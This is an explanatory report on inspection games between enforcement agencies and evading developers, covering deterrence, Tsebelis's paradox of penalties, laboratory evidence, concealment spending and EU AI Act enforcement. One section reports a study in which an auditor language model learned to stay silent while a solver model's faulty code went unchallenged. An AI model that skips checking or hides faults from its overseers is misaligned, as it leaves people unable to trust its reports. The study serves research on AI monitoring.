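# How Enforcement Agencies and Evading Developers Adapt to Each Other: Inspection Games, Evasion and Unrealistic Equilibria

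## The agency, the developer and the decision to comply

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between a party that must obey a rule and an authority that checks whether it does. The authority has too few inspectors to check everything, and the other party may gain by breaking the rule. The subject grew out of arms control. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates its first phase from about 1961, when analysts studied how to inspect a ban on nuclear tests. From 1968 the Non-Proliferation Treaty turned attention to accounting for nuclear material, which required statistics because measurements of such material are never exact. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion, environmental pollution and homeland security among later uses.

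An inspection game has two players, usually called the inspector and the inspectee. Here the inspector is the agency, which checks compliance and punishes violations, and the inspectee is the developer, which has to comply. A developer that breaks the rule and tries to escape detection is an evader.

### What each side wants and can observe

The developer wants to do what the rule forbids without paying a fine. Its payoff is zero if it complies and g if it violates the rule without being caught. If the agency catches it, the developer keeps the gain g but pays a fine F, so its payoff is g − F.

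The agency wants compliance, but each inspection costs it k in staff time and money. Catching a violation brings it a reward r, which may be recovered revenue, a warning to other firms or credit for the officials involved. The agency's best outcome is a developer that complies without being inspected. Its main decision is the audit rate q, the share of developers, months or sites that it inspects.

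The agency and the developer also have different information. In von Stengel's main example, a state may divert nuclear material in any of several periods, and the inspector has fewer visits than there are periods. The state can count the visits, so it knows how many remain. The inspector learns of a diversion only if he is on site when it happens, so he learns nothing from a period without a visit. Clean records are weak evidence of compliance, because the inspectee often produces them. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) builds its general model around an inspectee who can manipulate the data to conceal illegal acts. The developer knows what it has done but usually doesn't know whether it will be inspected next.

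### The deterrence condition

Economic work on the decision to comply goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. On this view offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in their costs and benefits. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

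p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment in money terms and U the offender's utility. A rise in either p or f lowers the total, so fewer people offend.

The formula becomes simpler for a developer that is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome in money. If p is now the probability of detection, violating brings g − p × F on average and complying brings zero. Violating does not pay when

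p × F > g.

The detection probability p is the audit rate q times the chance that an audit finds the violation. If every audit finds it, p equals q, and the condition becomes q > g/F. The ratio g/F is the deterrence threshold.

If a developer gains g = 10 from violating and the fine is F = 40, both in millions of euros, the threshold audit rate is 10/40, or 25%. At an audit rate of 20%, the expected fine is 8, so violating still gains the developer 2 on average. At 30%, the expected fine is 12 and violating loses 2. If audits miss half of all violations, the agency has to audit 50% of developers to get the same effect. If the fine is only 8, no audit rate is high enough, because a developer certain to pay it still gains 2.

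Enforcement does not always aim to deter everyone. In *Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) consider an act that does $1,000 of harm and is detected 25% of the time. They set the fine at $4,000, so that the expected fine equals the harm. A person who would gain $1,500 will still go ahead, and in their framework should, because the gain exceeds the harm. The deterrence condition determines only when a given violation stops being profitable, not whether it should be deterred.

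Becker cited estimates by Smigel and Ehrlich, based on US state data for seven felonies, in which offences fell as the probability and severity of punishment rose. Probability usually had the larger effect. This fits the theory, but it is hard to tell from such estimates whether punishment reduced crime, because the level of crime in a state also affects its policing.

### Why the audit rate is not like the weather

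The deterrence condition leaves out that response. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, compared a person without an umbrella, weighing the chance of rain before going out, with a driver in a hurry, weighing the chance of police before speeding. The chance of rain stays the same whether or not people go out, but the police have reason to patrol when drivers speed and to relax when they don't. Tsebelis used the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating a rational opponent as if it were nature, after the castaway who thought he was alone until he found a footprint.

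The condition p × F > g correctly gives the developer's best choice at any audit rate, but it does not explain why the agency picks a particular rate or whether it will keep to it. In Becker's model, the authorities do choose p, to minimise the total loss to society. Offenders respond to that choice, but the authorities do not then revise it in response to what offenders do.

Suppose, with the numbers above, that a new reporting rule takes effect and the agency audits 30% of developers. Violating loses 2 on average, so developers comply. After a year of audits that find nothing, the agency moves staff to other work and audits only 10%. Violating now gains 10 − 4 = 6 on average, so some developers start to violate and file reports that hide it. Then an audit finds a false report. The agency goes back to auditing 30% and also begins to check reports against records that the developer does not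 control. Violating loses on average again, so developers comply, the audits find nothing, and the agency is again under pressure to cut them.

Tsebelis describes the same loop between police and public, in which enforcement leads to compliance, compliance to relaxed enforcement, and relaxed enforcement to violation. This is reasoning about incentives, not the history of any police force. Real agencies may move through the loop more slowly or stop partway.

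### Best response, equilibrium and commitment

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has standard terms for the parts of this loop.

A player's best response is the choice with the highest payoff given what the other side is doing. At an audit rate of 20%, the developer's best response is to violate, which has a payoff of 2, compared with zero for complying. At 30%, its best response is to comply.

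A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. Suppose the fine is only 8 and a catch is worth more to the agency than an inspection costs. Then "always violate" and "always audit" form a Nash equilibrium. The developer still gains 2 after paying the fine, even though the agency catches it every time, and the agency would lose a profitable catch if it didn't inspect. An equilibrium therefore need not be a good outcome.

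With the fine back at 40, no pair of fixed choices has this property. The developer complies if the agency always audits, which removes the reason to audit, and violates if the agency never audits, which restores it. That leaves mixed strategies, in which a player chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, as when an agency draws one developer in four by lot each year. At an audit rate of exactly 25%, the developer in the example does equally well by violating and by complying. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) restates the standard result that the simplest inspection game has a single Nash equilibrium, in mixed strategies, so some inspection and some violation both persist. This can describe an industry even if no developer chooses at random, because a violation rate v of 10% can mean that each developer violates one time in ten or that one developer in ten always does.

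In a leader-follower, or Stackelberg, game, the agency commits to an inspection policy and announces it before the developer responds. If the agency commits to an audit rate of 26%, the expected payoff from violating is 10 − 10.4 = −0.4, and every risk-neutral developer with these payoffs complies. The agency must then keep auditing firms it expects to be innocent, even though its best response to full compliance would be to stop. In von Stengel's version of the game, an inspector who can commit does better than one who cannot, and the inspectee acts legally as long as any inspections remain.

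### Evasion and avoidance

All of this concerns evasion, which is illegal, rather than avoidance, which keeps to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A shop owner evades tax if she leaves cash sales off her tax return, and avoids it if she makes her husband a partner so that their shares of the profit fall into lower tax brackets.

The deterrence condition does not apply to avoidance. More audits and higher fines would not affect the shop owner's partnership, because an audit would find no violation to punish. She has no need to hide it either. The remedy is for whoever writes the rule to change it. In practice the boundary can be uncertain, since many tax systems have general anti-avoidance provisions that let the authorities disregard an arrangement with no real purpose except to escape tax. A developer near that boundary may not know which side it is on until a court decides.

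### Degenerate results and surprising ones

In this report, a degenerate result is one that is extreme or trivial, comes from a shortcut in the model, and disappears when the shortcut is removed. A well-known candidate is the result in Becker's essay that, if offenders are risk neutral, society can save on policing by cutting the probability of conviction almost to zero and raising the fine to match. Polinsky and Shavell report that the best fine is generally below the maximum once offenders dislike risk and the burden of that risk counts as a social cost. The case for almost no inspections and ruinous fines therefore rests largely on an assumption about offenders' attitude to risk. Von Stengel's game has a trivial case. When the violations still open to the inspectee are all worth nothing to him, every payoff is zero, so any strategy is as good as any other and the model predicts nothing.

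Other results look just as odd but are sound. Tsebelis showed that in his game a higher penalty leaves the equilibrium rate of violation unchanged and lowers the rate of enforcement. This result also depends on an assumption, that the agency adjusts its effort freely and cannot commit to a rate of enforcement. Some agencies are like that, and for them the result is a real warning. It would be an artefact if it depended on an assumption that no agency or evader resembles. People can disagree about which kind of assumption a result needs. In the exchange *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Bianco objected that police and public meet repeatedly, so the model should be a repeated game.

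### AI developers as a current case

Some AI rules now apply above a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate this number before training, others can verify it afterwards, and it roughly tracks capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* treats a threshold as a filter that triggers further scrutiny, not as a measure of risk, partly because better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given capability requires. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, which classifies it as a model with "systemic risk" and brings extra duties. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still gives that figure. The Commission can amend it by delegated act. Experts and EU governments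 had urged an update, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. A developer above the threshold may contest the classification by showing that its model poses no systemic risk (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

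EU regulation of AI models has all the parts of an inspection game. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million, so a violation worth €30 million would be profitable unless the chance of being caught and fined in full exceeded 10%. The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Developers also hold much of the relevant information. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers'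 own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them, including those on compute use.

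## The inspection game and the effect of higher penalties

In the simplest inspection game, the developer either violates the rule or complies, and the agency either inspects or does not. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own, and an inspection always finds any violation. Each cell of the table gives the developer's payoff first and the agency's second.

| | Agency inspects | Agency stays away |
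|---|---|---|
| **Developer violates** | g − F, r − k | g, 0 |
| **Developer complies** | 0, −k | 0, 0 |

Each side's best choice depends on what the other does only if two conditions hold. The fine must exceed the gain (F > g), so that a developer that expects an inspection complies. The reward for a catch must exceed the cost of an inspection (r > k), so that an agency that expects a violation inspects.

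Under these conditions no cell of the table is stable. The developer would gain by switching in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and the agency would gain by switching in the other two. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) compares this to a penalty kick in football. The goalkeeper wants to dive towards the ball and the kicker wants to shoot away from the goalkeeper, so a player who always picks the same side loses.

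### The mixed equilibrium

The only equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies, and each side's indifference determines the other side's rate. Suppose the agency inspects with probability q. Violating then brings the developer g − qF on average, and complying brings zero. The developer is willing to do sometimes one and sometimes the other only if g − qF = 0, which gives

q* = g/F.

This is the deterrence threshold again, now as the rate at which the agency ends up.

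Suppose next that the developer violates with probability v. An inspection brings the agency vr − k on average, and staying away brings zero. The agency is willing to mix only if vr − k = 0, which gives

v* = k/r.

The violation rate depends only on the agency's payoffs, so its formula includes neither the fine nor the developer's gain. The inspection rate depends only on the developer's payoffs.

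In the earlier example, a developer gains 10 by violating and is fined 40 if caught. If each inspection costs the agency 1 and each catch earns it 5, the agency inspects 25% of developers and 20% of developers violate. Suppose the legislature doubles the fine to 80. At the old inspection rate, violating loses 10 on average, so developers comply. The agency is then paying for inspections that catch nobody, so it cuts them until the rate reaches 10/80, or 12.5%, where violating breaks even. Violations return to 20%, because that is still the rate at which an inspection pays for itself.

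Among 100 developers, the agency used to catch five violators on average and now catches two or three. Each pays twice as much, so total fines are unchanged. The only effect of the higher fine is that the agency carries out half as many inspections. If the cost of an inspection had halved instead, violations would have fallen to 10% and the inspection rate would have stayed the same.

### Tsebelis's theorems

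This result is known as the paradox of penalties. Tsebelis proved it without assigning numbers to the payoffs. He assumed only that drivers prefer to speed when there are no police and to keep to the limit when there are, and that police prefer to enforce when drivers speed and not to when they don't. If B is what the police gain by enforcing when people speed, and C is what they lose by enforcing when nobody does, the equilibrium rate of speeding is C/(B + C). In the table above, B is r − k and C is k, so the rate is again k/r.

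Tsebelis found that rewards for good conduct, such as welfare measures that make an honest life more attractive, also leave crime unchanged at equilibrium and reduce policing. He accepted that harsher penalties and better welfare can both reduce crime in the short run, before the police adjust, but concluded that a lasting change in the rate of violation requires changing the monitoring agency's payoffs. He extended the argument to regulated industries and to supervisors in large organisations. It implies that supervisors should want strong rewards and penalties because these reduce the monitoring they need to do, not because subordinates will behave better.

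This strange conclusion might hold only if the players are unusually clever, so Tsebelis relaxed that assumption in several ways. If each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs, the frequencies of speeding and patrolling approach their original equilibrium values as the uncertainty shrinks. He also argued that the equilibrium survives if people switch to whichever action has worked better so far, and if a rational police force faces a short-sighted public. In the last case, police who patrol more often than in equilibrium find no speeders and want to cut back. This assumes that they have not committed to a patrol rate.

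He then allowed for several crimes and several kinds of enforcement. He argued that in a game with no stable pair of definite choices, when one player's payoffs change, either that player's probabilities stay the same and the opponent's change, or the player begins to mix a different set of actions. The second possibility leaves more room for deterrence than his summary suggests, because a heavy enough penalty for one offence could lead offenders to drop it and turn to others. His claim that such games always have a single mixed equilibrium is also too strong, since some larger games have several.

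Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, in which the criminologist Daniel Nagin judged the research too weak to confirm that penalties deter. This is only indirect support, because a real but modest effect could also produce inconclusive findings. Rauhut and Junker list later field studies with conflicting results.

### Objections to the paradox

Bianco and Ordeshook debated with Tsebelis whether a two-player, single-round game is enough. According to Rauhut and Junker, Bianco argued for a repeated game because the two sides could come to an arrangement in which one does not offend and the other does not inspect. Each would keep to it for fear that the arrangement would end. Higher penalties could then reduce crime, because fewer repeated meetings would be needed to sustain the arrangement.

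With the payoffs in the table, neither side would gain from such a deal, since both already average zero at the mixed equilibrium. The deal becomes attractive if undetected violations hurt the agency and inspections burden firms that comply, and both conditions are realistic. Tsebelis answered, and Rauhut and Junker agree, that such bargains are plausible only in small towns with few police officers and few inhabitants. That answer works better for speeding than for the largest AI models, because the few companies that develop them deal with the same officials year after year. But an agency that has agreed not to inspect will find it hard to know whether the developer is keeping to the deal.

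Tsebelis had already argued that the public need not act as a single player. The overall rates are the same if each driver pursues his own interests without thinking strategically.

A more damaging objection concerns the payoffs. The paradox assumes that the fine can rise while the agency's reward for a catch stays fixed. Chiarini and Marzano (2016), in *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?*, reply that the two are linked, and use a model of tax evasion to show what follows. A taxpayer owes T. If the revenue agency catches him evading, he pays the tax and a fine of d times the tax, and the agency collects both. An audit costs c. In equilibrium the agency audits with probability 1/(1 + d), and the taxpayer evades with probability

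c / (T(1 + d)).

The penalty rate d now appears in both formulas. If the tax is 10 and an audit costs 1, a fine equal to the tax gives an audit rate of 50% and an evasion rate of 5%. A fine of three times the tax lowers these rates to 25% and 2.5%. The evasion rate is still k/r, but r now includes the fine.

Chiarini and Marzano go too far when they say that the payoffs in a crime game cannot be independent. A detective, for example, earns nothing extra when a burglar gets a longer prison sentence. Whether a higher fine deters in this model depends on whether those who decide on inspections gain from it, through their budget, their reputation or their careers. A tax authority that politicians judge by revenue probably gains, but an inspectorate whose fines go into the general budget may not.

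Chiarini and Marzano also discuss an Italian law of 1982, popularly called "handcuffs to the dodgers", which made tax evasion a crime. Prosecutors received hundreds of thousands of reports, many of them about trivial or formal breaches, and the courts were overwhelmed. Governments also kept granting tax amnesties, at least 26 since 1973. Few evaders went to prison, and evasion remained widespread. Chiarini and Marzano conclude that the law failed because the state did not enforce the penalty, not because severe penalties don't work. But weak enforcement and continued evasion are also roughly what Tsebelis would have expected to follow a harsher penalty, so the episode does not settle the matter. In the game, criminal prosecution raised k by making each case more expensive for the state, and a higher k means more violations.

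Chiarini and Marzano also object to the idea that anyone chooses at random. At the mixed equilibrium, a taxpayer does equally well whatever he does, so he has no reason to use the equilibrium probabilities. They prefer the game theorist John Harsanyi's interpretation, in which each side knows a small detail about its own payoffs that the other does not. A taxpayer may believe he could win an appeal, and the revenue agency knows what an audit costs it. Each side makes a definite choice that looks random to anyone without that information.

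This explains the randomness, but it does not restore the effect of the fine when the private differences are small, because the frequencies then approach those of the original mixed equilibrium. Tsebelis had used the same argument in his own defence. If the differences are large, a higher fine can reduce violations. Suppose developers' gains range evenly from 0 to 20 and the cost of an inspection ranges evenly from 0 to 2 among the agency's offices, with the same averages as before. With a reward of 5, a fine of 40 gives a violation rate of about 17% and an inspection rate of about 42%. Raising the fine to 80 lowers these rates to about 9% and 23%, because the developers with the least to gain stop violating and the offices with the highest costs stop inspecting. The paradox holds exactly only if all the agency's offices stop inspecting at the same violation rate.

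Pradiptyo (2007), in *Does Punishment Matter?*, rebuilt the game's payoffs from research on criminal justice, most of it British. In the revised game, the severity of punishment may affect offending, but incentives for law-abiding people reduce it more reliably. This comparison holds only while the authority keeps its level of enforcement fixed. Tsebelis's result depends on that level changing, so the revised game is better evidence about the short run than about whether the effect lasts.

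### When rewarding the agency backfires

In the simultaneous game, paying the agency more for each catch reduces violations, since v* = k/r. But if the agency moves first and developers respond to its chosen inspection rate, a higher reward can increase violations.

An agency that earns enough from catching violators has a reason to let some developers violate. Suppose developers' gains from violating range evenly from 0 to 40 and the fine is 40. At an inspection rate q, every developer whose gain exceeds 40q violates, so the violation rate is 1 − q. Each inspection costs the agency 1, and each violation harms it by 5, whether or not it catches the violator. If the agency receives a reward of 5 for each violator it catches, it does best to inspect 90% of developers, and 10% violate. If the reward rises to 10, it does best to inspect only 70%, and 30% violate.

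The example holds only if the agency can set its inspection rate in advance and anticipate the response, and if the reward goes to whoever sets that rate. A bonus for individual inspectors, who take the level of violation as given, should have the more familiar effect.

### What people do in the laboratory

These accounts are hard to separate with field data, so Rauhut and Junker ran the game in a laboratory at the University of Leipzig, with 196 participants and 5,880 decisions. Participants earned money in a knowledge quiz and then became either potential thieves or inspectors for 30 periods. In each period, a computer put them into new groups of four, with two people who could steal from each other and one inspector for each of them. A thief gained 5 points and the victim lost 10. An inspector spent 5 points to inspect and received 10 for catching a thief, so k/r was one half.

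The fine was 6 points in one half of the experiment and 25 in the other. Half the sessions began with the low fine and half with the high one, so that effects of practice or boredom would not be mistaken for effects of the fine. Theory predicts an inspection rate of 5/6, or 83%, under the low fine and 5/25, or 20%, under the high one, and a theft rate of 50% under both. The table gives the range of the middle half of the period averages.

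| Fine and order | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, first half | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 25, second half | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |
| 25, first half | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 6, second half | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |

The higher fine reduced inspection, as Tsebelis would predict, but by much less than the equilibrium predicts. It also reduced theft, although the equilibrium predicts no change in theft. Both effects were statistically significant, and the effect on theft was larger.

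The participants also did not behave like Becker's offenders, who respond fully to the odds. Under the low fine, inspectors checked about half the time, so a theft gained 5 against an expected fine of about 3. Becker's offenders would always have stolen, but participants held back about a third of the time. Under the high fine, theft lost money on average, yet participants still stole in roughly two periods out of five. Inspectors were similarly unresponsive. Theft under the low fine was common enough to make inspecting profitable on average, but inspectors passed up almost half of their opportunities to inspect.

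Rauhut and Junker then tried to reproduce these numbers with simulated players. Each player kept a record of how often it had met an inspection or a theft, and chose whatever would have paid best at that frequency. Without any errors, the simulated rates swung up and down over time, but their averages matched the mixed equilibrium. The two models differed in where they added random noise:

- In the bounded learning model, noise distorts a player's estimate of what the other side is doing. With nothing but noise, thieves have no idea of the real inspection rate and steal with probability g/F. Their own payoffs then determine the theft rate, so a higher fine deters.
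- In the bounded decision-making model, noise affects the whole decision. With nothing but noise, everyone steals and inspects half the time.

The learning model did not reproduce the combinations of theft and inspection in the experiment at any level of noise. The decision-making model came close in all four conditions when noise made up about half of each decision. On this view, heavier punishment reduces theft because people are less strategic than the equilibrium assumes. If they were as strategic as it assumes, inspectors would respond to heavier punishment by inspecting less, which would cancel its effect on theft.

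The explanation is plausible but imprecise. Rauhut and Junker matched ranges rather than estimating the noise statistically, and they acknowledge that their results depend on the kind of noise they chose. A half-and-half mixture of calculation and chance also measures how far people were from the theory without explaining why. Quantal response models, a related approach, assume that people choose better options more often but not always. The data also suggest another possible explanation, since some participants stole or inspected much more than others throughout. In the example above, such differences were enough to make a higher fine reduce both rates. Coin-tossing would also produce the predicted theft rate of 50%, so a design with k/r at one half is not the sharpest test of that prediction.

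The theory also predicts that a higher reward for inspectors, r, will reduce theft and leave inspection unchanged. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this by varying the reward in a similar experiment with 200 participants. Theft fell, but inspection rose. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's incentives, as the theory predicts, but also to their own, contrary to the theory.

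The game also makes a testable and perverse prediction that rewarding developers for passing an inspection increases violations. If the agency pays a bonus b to each compliant developer it inspects, inspections become more expensive, and the equilibrium violation rate rises from k/r to (k + b)/(r + b). With the earlier numbers, a bonus of 1 would raise violations from 20% to 33%. A fine that goes to the agency has the opposite effect, as in the tax model. Daniele Nosenzo, Theo Offerman and their co-authors compared bonuses with fines in the laboratory. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, count that experiment among those in which offenders respond to penalties more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. Nosenzo's group later studied the repeated setting that Bianco had asked for, and in *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection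 Game* (2016) let inspectors choose whether to punish or reward.

### Language models as solver and auditor

Agarwal and colleagues also applied the game to AI training. One language model, the solver, writes code for a programming problem or declines to answer. Another, the auditor, reads the code and either writes a short test meant to expose a fault or stays silent. Both started as the same small coding model, with 7 billion parameters, and both learned by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The solver commits a violation when it submits wrong code. This can happen without intent if the training signal makes plausible wrong answers more likely.

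Their equilibrium has the same structure as the one above. The audit rate is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference between its reward for good work and its reward when caught. If false alarms cost nothing, the rate of misbehaviour is the cost of an audit divided by the reward for catching misbehaviour. A harsher penalty for the solver therefore reduces auditing but does not change the rate of misbehaviour.

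The experiments did not test this directly, because no run changed only the solver's penalty. But in one run, where both models trained under a fixed and reasonable-looking table of rewards, the auditor was staying silent 99.7% of the time by round 46 of 80, and faulty code went unchallenged. Agarwal and colleagues explain that once the solver had improved, the rewards gave the auditor too little reason to keep checking.

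That is only part of the explanation, since faulty code had not become rare. At the end of the run, about 60% of the solver's outputs on problems held back from training were still wrong. Under the reward table, the auditor lost 2 points for an invalid test and 1 for a false alarm, but nothing for staying silent about faulty code. An auditor that was not very good at finding bugs could therefore score best by reporting nothing, however many bugs there were. The equivalent in a human agency would be an inspector who is disciplined for a wrongful accusation but faces no consequences for a missed violation.

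Agarwal and colleagues got better results when the rewards kept changing. A controller switched among eight reward tables, favouring those that had recently produced good results by the overseer's standard, which valued correct code most and undetected errors least. The share of wrong answers fell from 62% to 29%, while under fixed rewards it stayed near 60%. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer. When the researchers forced it to attempt the problems it had declined, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% for all problems, so it had mostly declined problems it would have got wrong. On a separate coding benchmark, the solver again gave fewer wrong answers than the models trained under fixed rewards, but it declined so often that it scored worse by the overseer's standard. Each variant had a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

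They also propose, but have not yet tested, a remedy for the silent auditor. A judge would review every answer the auditor flags and a random share of those it passes. The auditor would lose reward for each fault the judge found among the passed answers, so staying silent would risk a penalty.

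## Spending on concealment

In the games so far, the developer chose only whether to violate. But a developer that violates can also pay to make the violation harder to find, for example by keeping a second set of records or hiring lawyers to delay an investigation. The fine then affects the chance of detection as well as the cost of being caught, which changes the case for large fines.

### Becker's case for large fines and few audits

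Becker wrote the loss that crime causes to society as

L = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × f × O,

where O is the number of offences, D the net harm they do, C the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and p and f are again the probability of conviction and the punishment. The factor b is the cost to society of each unit of punishment. It is above 1 for prison, because taxpayers pay for guards and buildings on top of what the prisoner loses. For a fine it is about zero, because someone else receives what the offender pays.

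If the authorities halve p and double f, a risk-neutral offender faces the same expected punishment. The number of offences, the harm and the last term stay the same, while the cost of enforcement falls. The authorities can keep cutting costs this way until p is close to zero and the fine equals everything offenders own. An agency that audits 25% of developers and fines violators 40 could instead audit 0.25% and fine them 4,000, which would deter violations equally well with a hundredth of the audits.

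The argument is even stronger for offenders who dislike risk, since a rare, heavy punishment deters them more than a frequent, light one. It fails for offenders who like risk. Becker inferred that many offenders like risk because, in the estimates he cited, the probability of punishment had a larger effect than its severity.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a mathematical study of people who game automated decision rules, finds the same extreme result for a private firm that sets both the audit rate and the penalty. If false accusations don't harm the firm, it cuts audits towards zero and raises the penalty without limit. The study rules this out by capping the penalty.

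### When the evader can pay to hide

In *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, Malik (1990) modelled offenders who can pay to reduce their chance of being caught and fined. He found that the best fine is then not necessarily the largest possible one, because hiding uses up labour and equipment that could have produced something, while a fine only moves money from one party to another.

An example shows how strongly hiding can blunt a fine. Suppose that a developer that spends x million euros on hiding a violation multiplies the chance of detection by e^(−x). Spending 1 cuts the chance by 63%, and spending 2 cuts it by 86%. The developer chooses x to minimise its total expected cost,

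x + qF × e^(−x).

The developer keeps spending on concealment until another euro would save no more than a euro in expected fines. If qF is above 1, this happens at x = ln(qF), where the expected fine has fallen to 1. Violating then costs the developer 1 + ln(qF) in total. The table gives the results for an audit rate of 25%.

| | Fine of 40 | Fine of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected fine without hiding | 10 | 100 |
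| Spending on hiding | 2.30 | 4.61 |
| Expected fine after hiding | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost of violating | 3.30 | 5.61 |
| Chance of detection | 2.5% | 0.25% |

Making the fine ten times as large adds only 2.30 to the cost of violating, and violators spend all of that on concealment. The agency collects no more per violator on average, because it catches a tenth as many and fines those it catches ten times as much.

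The model without hiding predicts that a developer that gains 5 from violating will comply at a fine of 40, since the expected fine of 10 is twice the gain. With hiding, violating costs the developer only 3.30, so it violates and keeps 1.70. The agency catches only one such violation in forty, so its records would seem to confirm the wrong prediction.

To deter this developer, the agency needs 1 + ln(qF) to exceed g, which requires a fine above e^(g−1)/q. That is about 218 million euros, compared with 20 million in the model without hiding. For a developer that gains 10 million euros, the required fine rises from 40 million to more than 32 billion. These figures depend on the assumption that a developer can reduce the chance of detection as close to zero as it likes by hiding.

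### When the largest fine is still best

The example does not by itself refute Becker. Spending on hiding depends only on qF, so an agency that audits 2.5% of developers and fines violators 400 produces the same hiding and deterrence as one that audits 25% and fines them 40, with a tenth as many audits.

Becker's exchange fails when the money spent on audits also makes hiding less effective. Suppose the agency pays for more thorough audits, and one in five finds a copy of the evidence that the developer could not reach. With an audit rate of 25% and a fine of 40, the developer now spends 2.08 on hiding, and violating costs it 5.08 in total. The agency could return to cheap audits and get the same deterrence by raising the fine to about 236, but each developer that still violated would then spend 4.08 on hiding. If enough of them did, society would lose more through hiding than the agency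 saved on audits.

Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extended Malik's analysis to the case where public spending on detection and offenders' efforts to avoid it reinforce each other. He showed that in this case, by contrast, the largest possible fine is always best if offenders' efforts respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. Replacing audits with heavier fines then reduces hiding as well as the agency's costs.

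Langlais also found that tougher policies can lead to fewer arrests even as more people commit crimes. So if an agency raises its fines and then catches fewer violators, it cannot tell from that alone whether the fines worked. *Too much or not enough crimes* (2007) considers offenders who protect their illegal gains in case they are caught, instead of hiding the offence. It again finds that a fine below the maximum is never best.

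Malik saw that treating offenders differently according to what they gain could also reduce spending on concealment. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, explains the idea with a court that can see each offender's gain. The court imposes no penalty if the gain exceeds the harm to society, and the largest possible penalty otherwise. The large penalty deters everyone who would face it, and the remaining offenders have no reason to hide because they face no penalty. Sanchirico objects that offenders would then try to hide how the harm compares with their gain.

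### Firms that are hard to inspect

Firms can build concealment into their plants. *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous* (Heyes, 1994) describes factories with "sanitised areas", clean sections whose only purpose is to occupy inspectors. US environmental inspectors had to start outside the perimeter fence with remote sensors, so a firm could make inspection harder by buying more land. One large chemical company fought the use of aerial photography up to the Supreme Court, which in 1986 limited inspectors to standard cameras.

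In Heyes's model, a firm may accidentally release a prohibited substance. It can spend money on care, which makes a release less likely, and on what he calls "uninspectability", which makes an inspection less likely to uncover one. It chooses how much to spend on each to minimise the sum of these costs and the expected fine. The agency sets the fine, how often it inspects and how thorough each inspection is.

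Heyes assumes that hiding achieves less against a thorough inspection, so more thorough inspections always lead the firm to take more care and spend less on being hard to inspect. More frequent inspections and higher fines encourage care by making a release more expensive, but they also give the firm more reason to make itself hard to inspect, and a firm that inspectors rarely catch has less reason to be careful.

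The effect of a higher fine on care depends on how well additional hiding works. Care increases if each further unit of hiding cuts the remaining chance of detection by a smaller percentage than the one before. If each further unit cuts it by a larger percentage, care falls and pollution rises. In the exponential example above, each unit cuts the chance by the same percentage, so once the firm spends anything on hiding, a higher fine increases hiding and leaves care unchanged.

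Heyes concludes that agencies should favour fewer but more thorough inspections than earlier theory suggested, especially in industries where firms have many ways to avoid scrutiny. He also expects the benefits of some reforms to fade, because a firm can take more care immediately but can change its plant only as old equipment wears out. When inspections become more frequent, pollution may therefore fall at first and then rise again as the firm installs equipment that is harder to inspect. An evaluation after a year or two would overstate the benefit. In Heyes's model, this happens without any change in the regulator, although critics often blame it on regulators growing too close to the industry.

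### Punishing the cover-up

Lawmakers often respond to cover-ups by punishing them. After the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which broadened the crime of obstructing justice. The US Sentencing Commission then effectively doubled the sentence for serious obstruction.

Sanchirico argues that penalties for concealment are a weak remedy. A penalty for fraud discourages fraud, but it gives people who still commit fraud a stronger reason to hide it. A penalty for hiding fraud likewise gives people who still hide it a stronger reason to cover up the hiding. Sanchirico cites a lawsuit over the collapse of the Sunbeam Corporation, in which a Florida court ordered the investment bank Morgan Stanley to hand over e-mails. The bank stonewalled, and when the court ordered it to produce documents about the stonewalling, it stonewalled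 again.

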